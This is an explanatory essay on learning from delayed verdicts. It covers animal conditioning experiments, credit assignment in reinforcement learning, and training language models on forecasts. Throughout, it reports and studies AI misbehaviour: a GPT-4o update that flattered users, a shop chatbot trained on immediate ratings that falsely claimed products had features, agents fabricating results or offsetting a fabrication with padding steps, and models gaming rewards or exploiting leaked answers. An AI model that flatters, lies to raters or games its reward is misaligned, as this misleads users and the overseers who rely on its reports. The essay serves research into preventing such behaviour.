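Some researchers think a delay should be measured relative to the time between rewards, rather than in seconds. A one-minute wait may be long when rewards arrive every two minutes and short when they arrive once a day. Psychologists had largely ignored the time between trials because nothing usually happens in it, according to *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (2025). Experiments in the late 1970s then showed that it has a large effect on how fast animals learn.

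Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, describe some of that work with pigeons, which learned to peck at a light that came on before food. A longer delay between the light and the food slowed learning, but not if the time between trials increased in the same proportion. What mattered was the ratio

*C* / *T*,

where *C* is the average time from one reward to the next and *T* is the average time from the cue to the reward. If food arrives every 600 seconds and the light comes on 10 seconds before it, the ratio is 60, which means that the light shortens the expected wait for food sixtyfold.

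Earlier studies of rats and mice had given mixed results, so Harris and Gallistel trained 14 groups of rats with ratios of spacing to delay from 1.5 to 300. The ratio strongly predicted how many pairings of light and food the rats needed before they responded to the light. Neither the delay nor the spacing had an effect of its own. Doubling the ratio reduced the number of pairings by a little over a third, compared with about half in pigeons. The difference came mainly from the groups with the highest ratios, which learned more slowly than expected, perhaps because untrained rats took some time to find the food.

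The delay did affect how strongly the rats responded after they had learned. Rats that waited less time for food checked for it more often, roughly in proportion to how frequently food came while the light was on. An animal could therefore learn about a late reward quickly and still respond to it weakly.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) kept the delay before the reward constant and changed only the time between trials. Thirsty mice heard a brief tone and received sugar water just over a second after it began. The researchers counted how many trials passed before a mouse began licking in response to the tone. The table shows the averages, and its last column multiplies the number of trials by the time between them.

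| Time between trials | Trials needed | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 minute | 94 | 1.6 hours |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 1.4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 3.6 hours |

When rewards were up to ten minutes apart, the mice needed about the same total training time however many rewards they received. They learned about ten times as much from each reward when the spacing was ten times as long. The rule did not hold at one hour, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials. Having fewer trials per day did not explain the result, because mice with only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned no faster per trial than those with fifty. The researchers found the same relationship with shocks, where tripling the time between them cut the number needed to a third.

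In a version of the experiment closer to an audit system, only half of the tones led to sugar water. The mice then needed about 45 rewards to learn, instead of 94. They learned about twice as much from each reward, so they needed about the same number of tones as before. By analogy, a reporter might learn more from each verdict if audits were rare, but would not learn more overall. However, by the end of training, the mice that learned licked in response to the tone less than half as often as in the earlier version, and two of the ten mice never showed that they had learned.

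This result conflicts with the ratio account. Leaving out half the rewards doubles both the time between rewards and the time the mouse spends hearing the tone per reward. The ratio stays the same, so the mouse should need the same number of rewards to learn. The two accounts made the same prediction for the groups in the table because the delay never changed and every tone led to a reward.

Burke and colleagues suggest that after each reward, the brain looks back at what came before it. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains why such a process should use a longer memory when events are rare. An animal that forgets quickly cannot link a reward to a cause that came long before it, but one that remembers for too long will find connections that do not exist.

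All these animals were learning that a cue predicts food or a shock, which came whatever they did. A person who learns from a verdict has to connect it with her own choice, and that kind of learning may follow different rules. Each reward in these experiments also arrived before the next cue, whereas people often make new reports before the verdicts on earlier ones arrive. A forecaster who makes one forecast a day and receives each verdict three years later will eventually get a verdict every day. The wait for each verdict is then far longer than the time between verdicts, and unless each verdict comes labeled with its forecast, she will struggle to match the two.

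## Credit assignment over long delays in reinforcement learning

A training program can match late verdicts to reports more easily than a forecaster can, because it can store each report under a number and attach the verdict when it arrives. The verdict's effect on the agent then depends on how much the training algorithm discounts late rewards and whether it can identify which of the agent's actions was at fault.

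### Discounting in steps

Reinforcement learning algorithms judge an action by its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula, in which later rewards count for less:

*Z* = *R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …

Here *R*₀ is the reward that comes with the action, *R*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on until the episode ends. The discount factor *γ* (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99, a reward 100 steps later has a weight of 0.37, and one 500 steps later has a weight of 0.0066, so a penalty of 15 after 500 steps counts for about 0.1. In the running example, the truthful report has the higher return only if the sanction follows within 40 steps.

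Exponential discounting in people has the same form, but in reinforcement learning the designer chooses the discount factor, gamma, so nobody has to estimate it. Raising gamma to 0.999 would extend the limit in the running example from 40 steps to about 400. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a 2018 method that adjusts gamma automatically during training, and they note that changing gamma can shift credit between early and late actions.

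The discount factor, gamma, reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay, however long a step lasts. A program that makes 15 moves a second in a video game takes about half a minute to complete 500 steps, while one that orders stock for a shop once a week takes almost ten years. With a gamma of 0.99, a reward at the end of either period has the same weight, 0.0066.

A late verdict on a single answer may therefore not be discounted at all. Suppose a developer treats each answer as a complete episode, keeps the record and receives the verdict six months later. No steps separate the answer from its reward, so the verdict counts as much as it would have on the first day, provided the developer has not replaced the model by then. If the developer instead treated the model's whole working life as one episode, with each answer as a step and 100 answers a day, the verdict would arrive about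 18,000 steps later and count for almost nothing.

An agent might also make a false report partway through a long task, such as misreporting a test result early on and then taking thousands more steps to finish a piece of software. The designer can set gamma to 1 so that the final verdict counts in full for every step, but the algorithm still has to find the step that caused the failure. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which the first move alone determines whether the agent gets the reward, even though all the later moves are closer in time to it.

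### Passing blame back through an episode

The simplest approach, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the episode ends and use the actual return to update the estimated value of every action in it. These estimates are unbiased (right on average) because they come from real outcomes, but they are noisy because the return reflects everything that happened after the action, including luck.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the return that each action leads to. After every step, it calculates an error:

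error = reward + *γ* × (estimate for the next step) − (estimate for this step).

It then moves the estimate for this step by a fraction of the error (the fraction is called the learning rate). This update is less noisy because the estimate for the next step summarises many past episodes, rather than the outcome of just one. But the estimates start out as guesses, so they are biased until information about the final reward has propagated back to earlier steps.

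The estimates for early steps can take many runs to reflect a penalty at the end of a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and always ends with a penalty. The first run changes only the estimate for the last step, and the second run begins to change the one before it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the estimate for the first step takes about 97 runs to get halfway to its correct value. With twenty steps, it takes about 200.

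The algorithm needs far more runs if it weights all its past experience equally, so that its hundredth update moves an estimate by only a hundredth of the error. It then needs about 9,000 runs for ten steps and nearly 200 million for twenty, because the average still includes all the early runs in which the later steps looked harmless. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD learning needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps of delay.

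Eligibility traces speed this up. Each action leaves a mark that fades by a factor of *γλ* at every step, where *λ* (lambda) is another number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. When an error occurs, the algorithm corrects its estimates for all the marked actions at once, in proportion to the remaining strength of each mark. With a lambda of 0 this is ordinary TD learning, and with a lambda of 1 it behaves much like the Monte Carlo method. If gamma is 0.99 and lambda is 0.9, an action ten steps before the error receives about 32% of the full correction, and one fifty steps before receives 0.3%.

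Traces therefore still assign most of the blame to recent actions. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks up a key, wanders around for hundreds of steps and then opens a door to reach the reward. The wandering gets more credit than picking up the key. They report that methods relying only on closeness in time usually do poorly when effects are delayed. After a late verdict against an early report, such methods mainly discourage whatever the agent did last.

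### One false report among many steps

A long task can still be easy to learn from. Suppose an agent chooses between two options at each of *N* steps by tossing a coin. At one step the options are a truthful report and a false one, and the task succeeds if the report is true and fails if it is false. After a single failed run, any of the *N* choices could be the cause. But an irrelevant choice matches the outcome only by luck, and the chance that it does so consistently over twenty runs is about one in 500,000. Twenty runs will therefore almost always be enough to identify the report among 1,000 steps, and thirty runs will almost always be enough for a million steps.

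The difficulty comes when the other steps also affect the reward. Suppose now that a false report lowers the final score by 1, while each of the other steps raises or lowers it by 0.5 at random, perhaps because a website happens to be up or down. The standard deviation of their combined effect is

0.5 × √(*N* − 1).

The table shows how many runs it takes before the average difference between runs with and without the false report is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. The counts are for the case where half the runs contain the false report.

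| Steps in the task | Effect of the false report | Standard deviation from other steps | Runs needed | Total steps in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 36 | 360 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 396 | 39,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 15.8 | 3,996 | About 4 million |

A task ten times as long needs about ten times as many runs, and each run is also ten times as long, so the total number of steps grows about a hundredfold. It grows further if the agent rarely lies. If only 1% of runs contain a false report, the 100-step task needs about 10,000 runs instead of 396.

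Discounting can reduce this noise, which gives designers a reason to use it even when they care equally about early and late rewards, but it can also make late verdicts almost useless. Suppose the random gains and losses are spread evenly over 500 steps. If the penalty for a false report comes five steps after it, lowering gamma from 1 to 0.99 cuts the number of runs needed from 2,000 to about 220. If the penalty comes at the end of the 500 steps, the same change raises the number to more than 4.6 million, because it shrinks the penalty far more than the noise.

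### Early methods for finding the right step

In 2018, Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced RUDDER, a method that treats finding the responsible step as a prediction problem. It trains a neural network on completed episodes to predict the final return from what the agent did. The network makes a new prediction after each step, and the change in the prediction becomes that step's reward. If the predicted return is 0.8 before a false report and 0.2 from then on, the report immediately gets a reward of −0.6 and the later steps get zero.

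Redistributing the return in this way provably leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the rewards in each episode still add up to the same total. A poor predictor slows learning but does not change which behaviour is optimal. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than TD learning with eligibility traces. Adding it to a standard algorithm for Atari games improved the scores, most clearly in games where rewards come late.

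The method can single out a false report only if something in the record suggests that such reports tend to fail. If an invented figure looks exactly like a genuine one, the prediction will not change when the agent writes it down. The prediction will drop at a later step, when a sign of trouble appears, and the method will assign the blame to that step. An agent that discovers and reports its own earlier mistake could therefore be punished for the discovery.

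Later methods divided the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share. Another learns a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the final return, and a third does this with random samples of the steps, which saves computation but is less accurate.

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung and colleagues, 2018) uses the agent's memory to assign credit to earlier events. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, the agent stores events in an external memory and can retrieve them later. When it retrieves an old event, the algorithm adds the value of the current situation to the moment when the event happened, skipping everything in between. In one of the paper's test tasks, an agent picks up a key, spends a long time collecting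 apples for small rewards, and then uses the key to open a door. If the agent retrieves its memory of picking up the key when it reaches the door, the algorithm can credit that action directly, skipping the time spent collecting apples.

Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind consistently improve on TD learning in the experiments their inventors report, but that no theory guarantees better credit assignment. A 2021 method assumes that a single step is responsible for the final reward, which would suit a case with only one false report, but it works reliably only within a narrow range of settings.

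Hung and colleagues' approach relies on memory, but an agent can remember an action without knowing what it caused. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) defines separate lengths for memory and credit assignment and tests the two abilities separately. For instance, an agent may need memory to quote a figure it read 1,000 steps ago, and credit assignment to learn that a false figure it wrote at step 10 made the task fail at step 1,000.

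In reinforcement learning experiments, transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, could handle memory lengths of up to 1,500 steps, but they did not improve credit assignment over long delays. So a model may have its whole working record available when its work is judged and still learn the wrong lesson, if the training algorithm assigns credit or blame to the wrong steps. However, the experiments used toy problems and other standard tasks, and a modern language model can read the record and comment on it, which those agents could not do.

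### Long tasks for language models

Training has since moved to much longer tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. A model working on a hard competition problem may write 10,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering. An agent repairing software may use several hundred thousand tokens over 20 to more than 100 turns, each consisting of a model response and the result of any tool it used. Often the only reward is for success at the end.

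A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so every token in a successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in a failed one gets −0.25. The formula has no discount factor (gamma), so in a failed attempt a false statement at the beginning gets the same negative credit as one at the end, and so does every honest and useful sentence.

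Zhang estimates that with 100 turns, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang says that no such multiplier holds in general, because the noise also depends on the task. The coin-tossing examples support the second statement. When the other steps added noise, the number of runs needed grew in proportion to the length of the task, but without that noise, ten more runs were enough for a task a thousand times as long. Still, Zhang cites a 2025 study in which agents trained with one score per attempt ended up repeating the same safe actions.

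The most direct way to judge a single step is to run the task again from that point. The VinePPO algorithm does this in mathematics by having the model continue several times from a point in the middle of its solution and using the average result as the value of that point. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a report but only one of eight succeeds from just after it, the report probably caused the drop.

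This takes a lot of compute and time in long tasks. One software setup that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Running eight continuations from every turn would require 512 partial runs and, if the turns are about equally long, roughly 34 million tokens to assess one attempt. Restoring the environment to the right state can also take seconds to minutes each time.

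A late check adds a further cost, because each continuation ends with its own result, and somebody has to check whether it is correct. If a check takes six months, the developers can run all 512 at the same time and still wait only six months, but they have to pay for 512 checks instead of one.

Several methods avoid the extra runs:

- AgentPRM trains a second model to estimate the value of each turn, using TD learning. Zhang reports that it needed about an eighth as much data as training such a model on repeated continuations.
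- GiGPO looks for moments when different attempts at a task reached the same situation, and compares what the agent did next in each. It beat GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.
- CARL updates the model only at turns where it was unsure what to do. It matched full training in its tests with 72% fewer updates.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) combines a score for the whole attempt with a score for the individual step, and sets the mixture separately for each decision. The method estimates how critical a decision was from how improbable the model's own response was. This calculation reuses numbers that training already produces, so it adds almost no computation. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it had the highest average success rates of the methods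 compared on ALFWorld and WebShop.

Neither of these last two ideas seems well suited to finding false reports. A model that has learned to bluff makes false statements without hesitation, so a method that looks for unsure or improbable responses may treat them as routine. ALFWorld and WebShop tasks are also fairly short, at 5 to 20 turns.

Other methods use a critic to judge each step, a model that may have information the agent lacked. In SWEET-RL, the critic is given the correct answer and the rest of the attempt during training, while the agent gets only what it will have when deployed. This could work well with late verdicts, because once the truth is known, a critic could use it to review the stored record and mark the sentence where the agent went wrong. It would need only one verdict per task. The critic could still be wrong, particularly if it penalizes every step that preceded a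 bad outcome.

If the algorithm adds up the step scores, an agent can make up for a false step with many harmless ones. For example, ten unnecessary checks that each score +0.1 would cancel out a fabricated result that scores −1. A 2025 method called PURE uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of their sum, so the fabrication still counts as −1 no matter how many unnecessary checks follow it.

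Better credit assignment does not make the verdict arrive sooner. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) notes that research on step-level credit mainly improves how training distributes an external reward. A developer can score steps earlier by asking a judge model whether each one looks right, but the judge still has to assess a report before anyone can check it, which was the original problem. Agents trained this way would learn to write steps that look right to the judge.

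### What remains hard

Pignatelli and colleagues complained in 2023 that researchers lacked shared tests for credit assignment and often could not reproduce one another's results. Zhang describes a similar situation three years later. Few papers on agents use the same tests, and only ten of the 42 papers read closely reported repeating the training to see whether the result held. Researchers have also tested most methods on tasks of only 5 to 30 turns. The reported gains are therefore weak evidence about an agent that works for hundreds of turns, let alone for weeks on a research project.

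It is also unclear whether developers should spend a fixed budget on more attempts with crude credit assignment or fewer attempts with precise credit assignment. Zhang found no systematic comparison but suspects that precise credit assignment becomes better as tasks get longer.

Pignatelli and colleagues pointed out that most methods learn from scratch which actions matter, whereas a person facing a new task already has a good idea. Using language models as critics has begun to close this gap, because they start with such knowledge. A language model can identify an unsupported claim as a more likely cause of failure than a badly formatted table without needing thousands of runs.

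Good credit assignment cannot help if the agent never tries the better action. Pignatelli and colleagues note that experiments often confuse this problem, known as exploration, with credit assignment, because both look like a failure to learn. Suppose a model always gives a confident answer when it doesn't know. Its record then has no examples of it admitting ignorance, so no algorithm can learn from that record that doing so would have earned more reward. A larger penalty for wrong answers won't help unless something first leads the model to try admitting ignorance.

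Zhang proves with a simple construction that even a complete written record may not show whether an action helped. For example, an agent might phone a source before reporting in half of its runs, because of something it noticed that the record leaves out, and succeed in every run. The runs with a call might have failed without it, or the other runs might have failed if the agent had called. The record would look the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it whether calling helps or does harm.

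To find out whether a different action would have changed the outcome, developers have to restore the original situation and try that action. After six months that may be impossible, since web pages change and databases get new entries. If they expect a late verdict, they would therefore need to save a copy of the agent's environment along with its report, before the environment changes.

Finally, an agent can act well and still be wrong, like the honest forecaster whose prediction fails. Zhang distinguishes an agent that had the information and chose badly from one that had no way to get it. Most current methods assign credit by outcome and ignore this difference, so they penalize an honest mistake as much as a lie.

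## Training language models on verdicts that come months later

Even a training algorithm that always identified the step responsible for an error would have to wait for the verdict, and the model would keep answering in the meantime. If a language model gives 1,000 answers a day and each verdict takes 180 days, people will have received 180,000 answers before the developer learns whether the first one was true. From then on, 1,000 verdicts arrive every day, each about an answer given 180 days earlier.

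Corrections are slow too. If the first verdicts lead the developer to change the training, it must wait another 180 days for evidence on whether the change worked. In three years it can complete about six such rounds, compared with more than a thousand if checks took a day.

### What a backlog costs

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) analyze how much delayed verdicts can worsen a learning algorithm's regret, the gap between the reward it collects and the reward of the best single strategy chosen with hindsight. Delay adds a limited amount to the regret if outcomes follow fixed odds, but it multiplies their bound on the regret if outcomes can change in any way (the adversarial setting).

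The easier case is when each way of answering has a fixed chance of being right. Suppose the model can answer in two ways, one right 80% of the time and the other 70%. Each use of the worse way adds 0.1 wrong answers on average. At worst, the algorithm uses it for all 180,000 answers in the backlog, so the delay adds at most 18,000 wrong answers. That is 1.8% of the first million answers and 0.18% of the first ten million.

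The loss stays limited because a six-month-old verdict is as informative as a new one when the odds never change. Joulani and colleagues propose an algorithm that stores the verdicts in a queue for each way of answering. An ordinary learning algorithm then draws on the queues and learns as it would have without any delay.

In the adversarial setting, an old verdict may reveal nothing about today's question. The proposed method runs many copies of an ordinary algorithm. Each copy answers one question, waits for the verdict, learns from it and only then answers another. With 180,000 verdicts outstanding, this takes 180,001 copies, each of which answers about two questions a year and learns nothing from the others. If the regret of one copy grows with the square root of the number of questions, as is typical, the total for *n* questions with *G* verdicts outstanding is at most proportional to

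(*G* + 1) × √(*n* / (*G* + 1)) = √(*n*(*G* + 1)).

The backlog therefore multiplies the bound by √180,001, or about 424. Ignoring constants, an algorithm without delay needs 100 questions to bring its guaranteed average regret down to 0.1. With the backlog it needs 18 million, which takes 49 years at 1,000 a day.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and an algorithm that pools its verdicts may do far better on ordinary questions. But an opponent could keep the right answer the same for 180,001 questions and then change it, so that every verdict came too late to help. Earlier work had proved that no method can avoid the multiplied regret when each verdict also shows how every other answer would have scored. Joulani and colleagues had no such proof for the harder case, in which the algorithm learns only how its own answer scored.

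Most real questions lie between the two settings. The share of drug trials that succeed changes slowly, so old verdicts on forecasts about trials remain useful. People who try to trick a model into false statements change their methods when the old ones stop working, so a verdict on last spring's methods may be useless. In both settings, the bounds depend on how many verdicts are outstanding rather than how many days they take. A developer could therefore limit the effect of the delay by releasing the model to only a few users until the first verdicts arrive.

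The result for fixed odds also assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome, which is often false. Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 1,000 firms will go bankrupt within a year, and 100 do, evenly spread over the year. After six months, the only verdicts available are for the 50 firms that have already failed. A developer who trains on verdicts as they arrive will teach the model that every firm fails. The remedy is to hold back the early verdicts until the year is over, but this lengthens the delay.

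### When a newer model has taken over

By the time a verdict arrives, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT that October, though not from the API. If a verdict took 180 days, one on an answer from the model's first week would arrive at about the time of that removal.

The developer can still use the verdict to train a successor, but the answer is then stale data, because an earlier model produced it. The usual correction is the importance ratio:

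ratio = probability that the current model gives this answer / probability that the old model gave it.

The training algorithm multiplies the credit for each old answer by the current model's probability of giving that answer, divided by the old model's. Each kind of answer then counts as often as the current model would give it. Suppose the old model admitted ignorance on 10% of hard questions and bluffed on the other 90%, while the current model admits ignorance on 40% and bluffs on 60%. The algorithm multiplies the credit for each old admission by four and the credit for each old bluff by two-thirds.

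No ratio can help if the old model never admitted ignorance. Long answers are a problem even when the two models are similar, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current model is 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is about 21,000. If it is 1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004. A handful of old answers can then determine the whole update.

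GRPO, the training method described earlier, therefore applies the ratio to each token separately and usually clips it to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a rewarded token has become 20% more likely than it was under the old model, rewarding it further has no effect.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests the effect of training on stale data, using a small model and school mathematics problems. The model trained on each batch of answers for 32 updates in a row, so the last updates used answers from a version about 32 updates old. When a clipped ratio corrected for staleness, final accuracy was between 52.1% and 53.8%, about the same as the 52.6% reached with fresh data. Two runs with no correction reached 48.1% and 49.1%, and two that used the ratio without clipping did no better, at 48.0% and 46.3%.

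Other experiments found less tolerance for stale data. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for all three algorithms when staleness rose from 4 updates to 16. *BAPO* (2025) reports that staler data made training less stable and the model explore less. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) argues that old answers remain informative but that the usual clipping discards too much of them. Widening the clipping range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning. The paper traces the remaining damage to updates that penalize text the current model is now very unlikely to write.

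Another approach compares the old model with a fixed target rather than with the current model. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) takes this approach, noting that the usual ratio "inevitably diverges" as updates accumulate. Training stayed largely stable on data up to 24 updates old.

All these delays are much shorter than six months. *RLAX* (2025) describes a large training system that accepted data up to 32 updates old because this cut the average time per step from 75 seconds to 45. At that pace, 32 updates take 24 minutes, and 180 days of continuous training would take about 346,000 updates. The stale data in these experiments also came from slightly earlier versions of the same model, whereas a successor may have a different design and training text. The results are encouraging for engineers who want faster training, but they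 provide almost no evidence about training a successor on verdicts about a retired model.

A simpler solution for many reports is to keep the question and the outcome and discard the old answer. If the question was whether a bill would pass, the developer can give the successor model the same question and documents, and score its new answer against the known result. This does not work for advice, because if a laboratory followed the old model's suggestion and failed, nobody knows whether the successor's different suggestion would have succeeded.

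### A live system with a one-day delay

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on their own forecasts of future events. Each evening the system took 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a two-degree range. The model made four attempts at each question, searching the web and giving a probability each time. The system stored these attempts, looked up the outcomes the following evening, assigned rewards and updated the model.

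Over eight days of this training, the forecasts generally became more accurate, and the stated probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. All three models also improved on a separate benchmark with other kinds of questions. So stored answers can train a model once the outcomes are known, at least when the wait is short. On the system's schedule, each batch of answers came from a model one training round behind the one it updated. With a 180-day delay and the same daily rounds, the answers would come from a model 180 rounds behind.

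Even a one-day delay was often too short. On average, about 36% of the questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, because the event had been postponed or cancelled or the source had not yet published a result. The system permanently dropped these questions. Han and colleagues regard this as a waste of training data and leave longer delays to future work. Dropping the questions may also bias the forecasts, because a model that was too confident a vote would pass on time is not penalized when the vote is postponed.

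### Approval in place of a verdict

While they wait for verdicts, developers usually train the model on a signal that is available immediately, most often ratings from people or from another model. Training on people's ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person who rates a piece of advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess.

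In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

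In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reproduced the problem in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products, and a customer, played by another language model, had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

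Training the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation raised those ratings, but the customers' actual results declined and eventually became negative. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the chatbot claimed two did.

Their alternative is to have a language model simulate what happens after the purchase, so that the evaluator sees whether the product meets the requirement before rating the conversation. In a study, 200 people each used a chatbot trained in one of the two ways, rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

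| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result for the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row alone would mislead a developer. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, although one had often lied.

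Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, the original model scored 0.44 on average. The average rose to 0.50 after hindsight training in the shop and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. That is a good reason to expect less flattery, but an inaccurate simulation can still give wrong verdicts. If it wrongly predicts that a line of research will fail, it will penalize a model that honestly recommends that research.

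The shop example also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because somebody already knew whether each television had 8K resolution. When nobody can settle a question yet, the simulator can only guess the answer. Simulated hindsight could then stop a model from benefiting by misleading its raters before the real verdict arrives, but that verdict would still be needed to correct the simulator.

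### Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers can often train a model on forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. A language model's knowledge ends at roughly the date of its latest training text, so developers can ask it to predict later events whose outcomes they already know. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) call waiting for new events "too slow as a feedback loop" and build their training questions from old news instead.

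In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before the question closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model gave a probability, and its penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

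Standard GRPO made the model overconfident, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule and honest forecasts should have earned the best expected score. This happened because standard GRPO divides the differences in reward between attempts at the same question by the standard deviation of those rewards.

A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts can stop doing so when the training algorithm rescales the reward. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19, so the honest forecast scores better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes these differences the same size, and the 100% forecast then earns more reward on average because it scores better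 nine times out of ten. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same company, trained a larger model on 5,120 questions generated from news. It used a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more heavily. If an event happens, the penalty is 4.6 if the model gave it a 1% chance, compared with 0.7 if the model gave it a 50% chance. The table shows the Brier scores from both studies. Metaculus is a forecasting website where people write the questions.

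| Study | Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |

The 2025 result combines seven forecasts per question from a model that had also trained on 100,000 generated questions. Both trained models beat much larger ones, so the training clearly improved their forecasts. But the Polymarket prices at the time of the forecasts, set by people with money at stake, scored 0.151, much better than the 2025 model.

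In both studies, somebody else had chosen the news the model saw. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for its own evidence, with filters to block anything published after the question's cutoff date. After training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, the model was 30 to 40% better calibrated and searched less often. It scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better).

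That lead is far too small to mean much with 265 questions. If the score works as it does in the 2025 study, a model that answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten both models. The questions may simply have been very hard. The more interesting result is that the trained model cost about 5% as much as its rival.

*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the loss from imperfect forecasting has two parts. One comes from evidence that the model failed to find, and the other from stating a probability that differs from what its evidence supports. The second part matters more for truthful reporting. A better score does not show whether a model has become more honest or better informed, so a study would have to measure the two parts separately.

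Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad reasoning. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so Chandak and colleagues prefer questions with open answers, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. Their model names an answer and states the probability, *p*, that it is right. If the model reports *p* honestly, its expected score is *p*². Improving its chance of being right from 2% to 5% raises the expected score by only 0.002, while going from 80% to 83% raises it by 0.049. This helps explain their finding that the score alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. Rewarding correctness alone made the model's stated probabilities less reliable, so they combined the two rewards.

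Judgements about research seem open to similar problems. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models to predict which of two ideas will work better. In early trials with reinforcement learning alone, the models earned the reward without doing the task as intended, and left their reasoning incomplete. In later trials, the researchers showed the model examples of scientific argument before starting reinforcement learning.

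### Leaked answers

Training on past events works only if the model has no access to their outcomes. The answer can leak through the model's training text, a news article that an editor updated later, a search engine's ranking or the wording of the question. A model rewarded for using these leaks learns to look for them, but they will be missing when it forecasts future events. When Chandak and colleagues trained on questions without removing the leaks, their model became worse at forecasting.

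Answers can leak in subtle ways. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June and includes one that asks whether something will happen by December. That question can have resolved by June only if the event happened, so its inclusion gives away the answer. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 test set by keeping only questions originally due to close before they collected the data. They also had another model flag news stories with information from after the forecast date, and they tested only on forecasts made after every training question had resolved.

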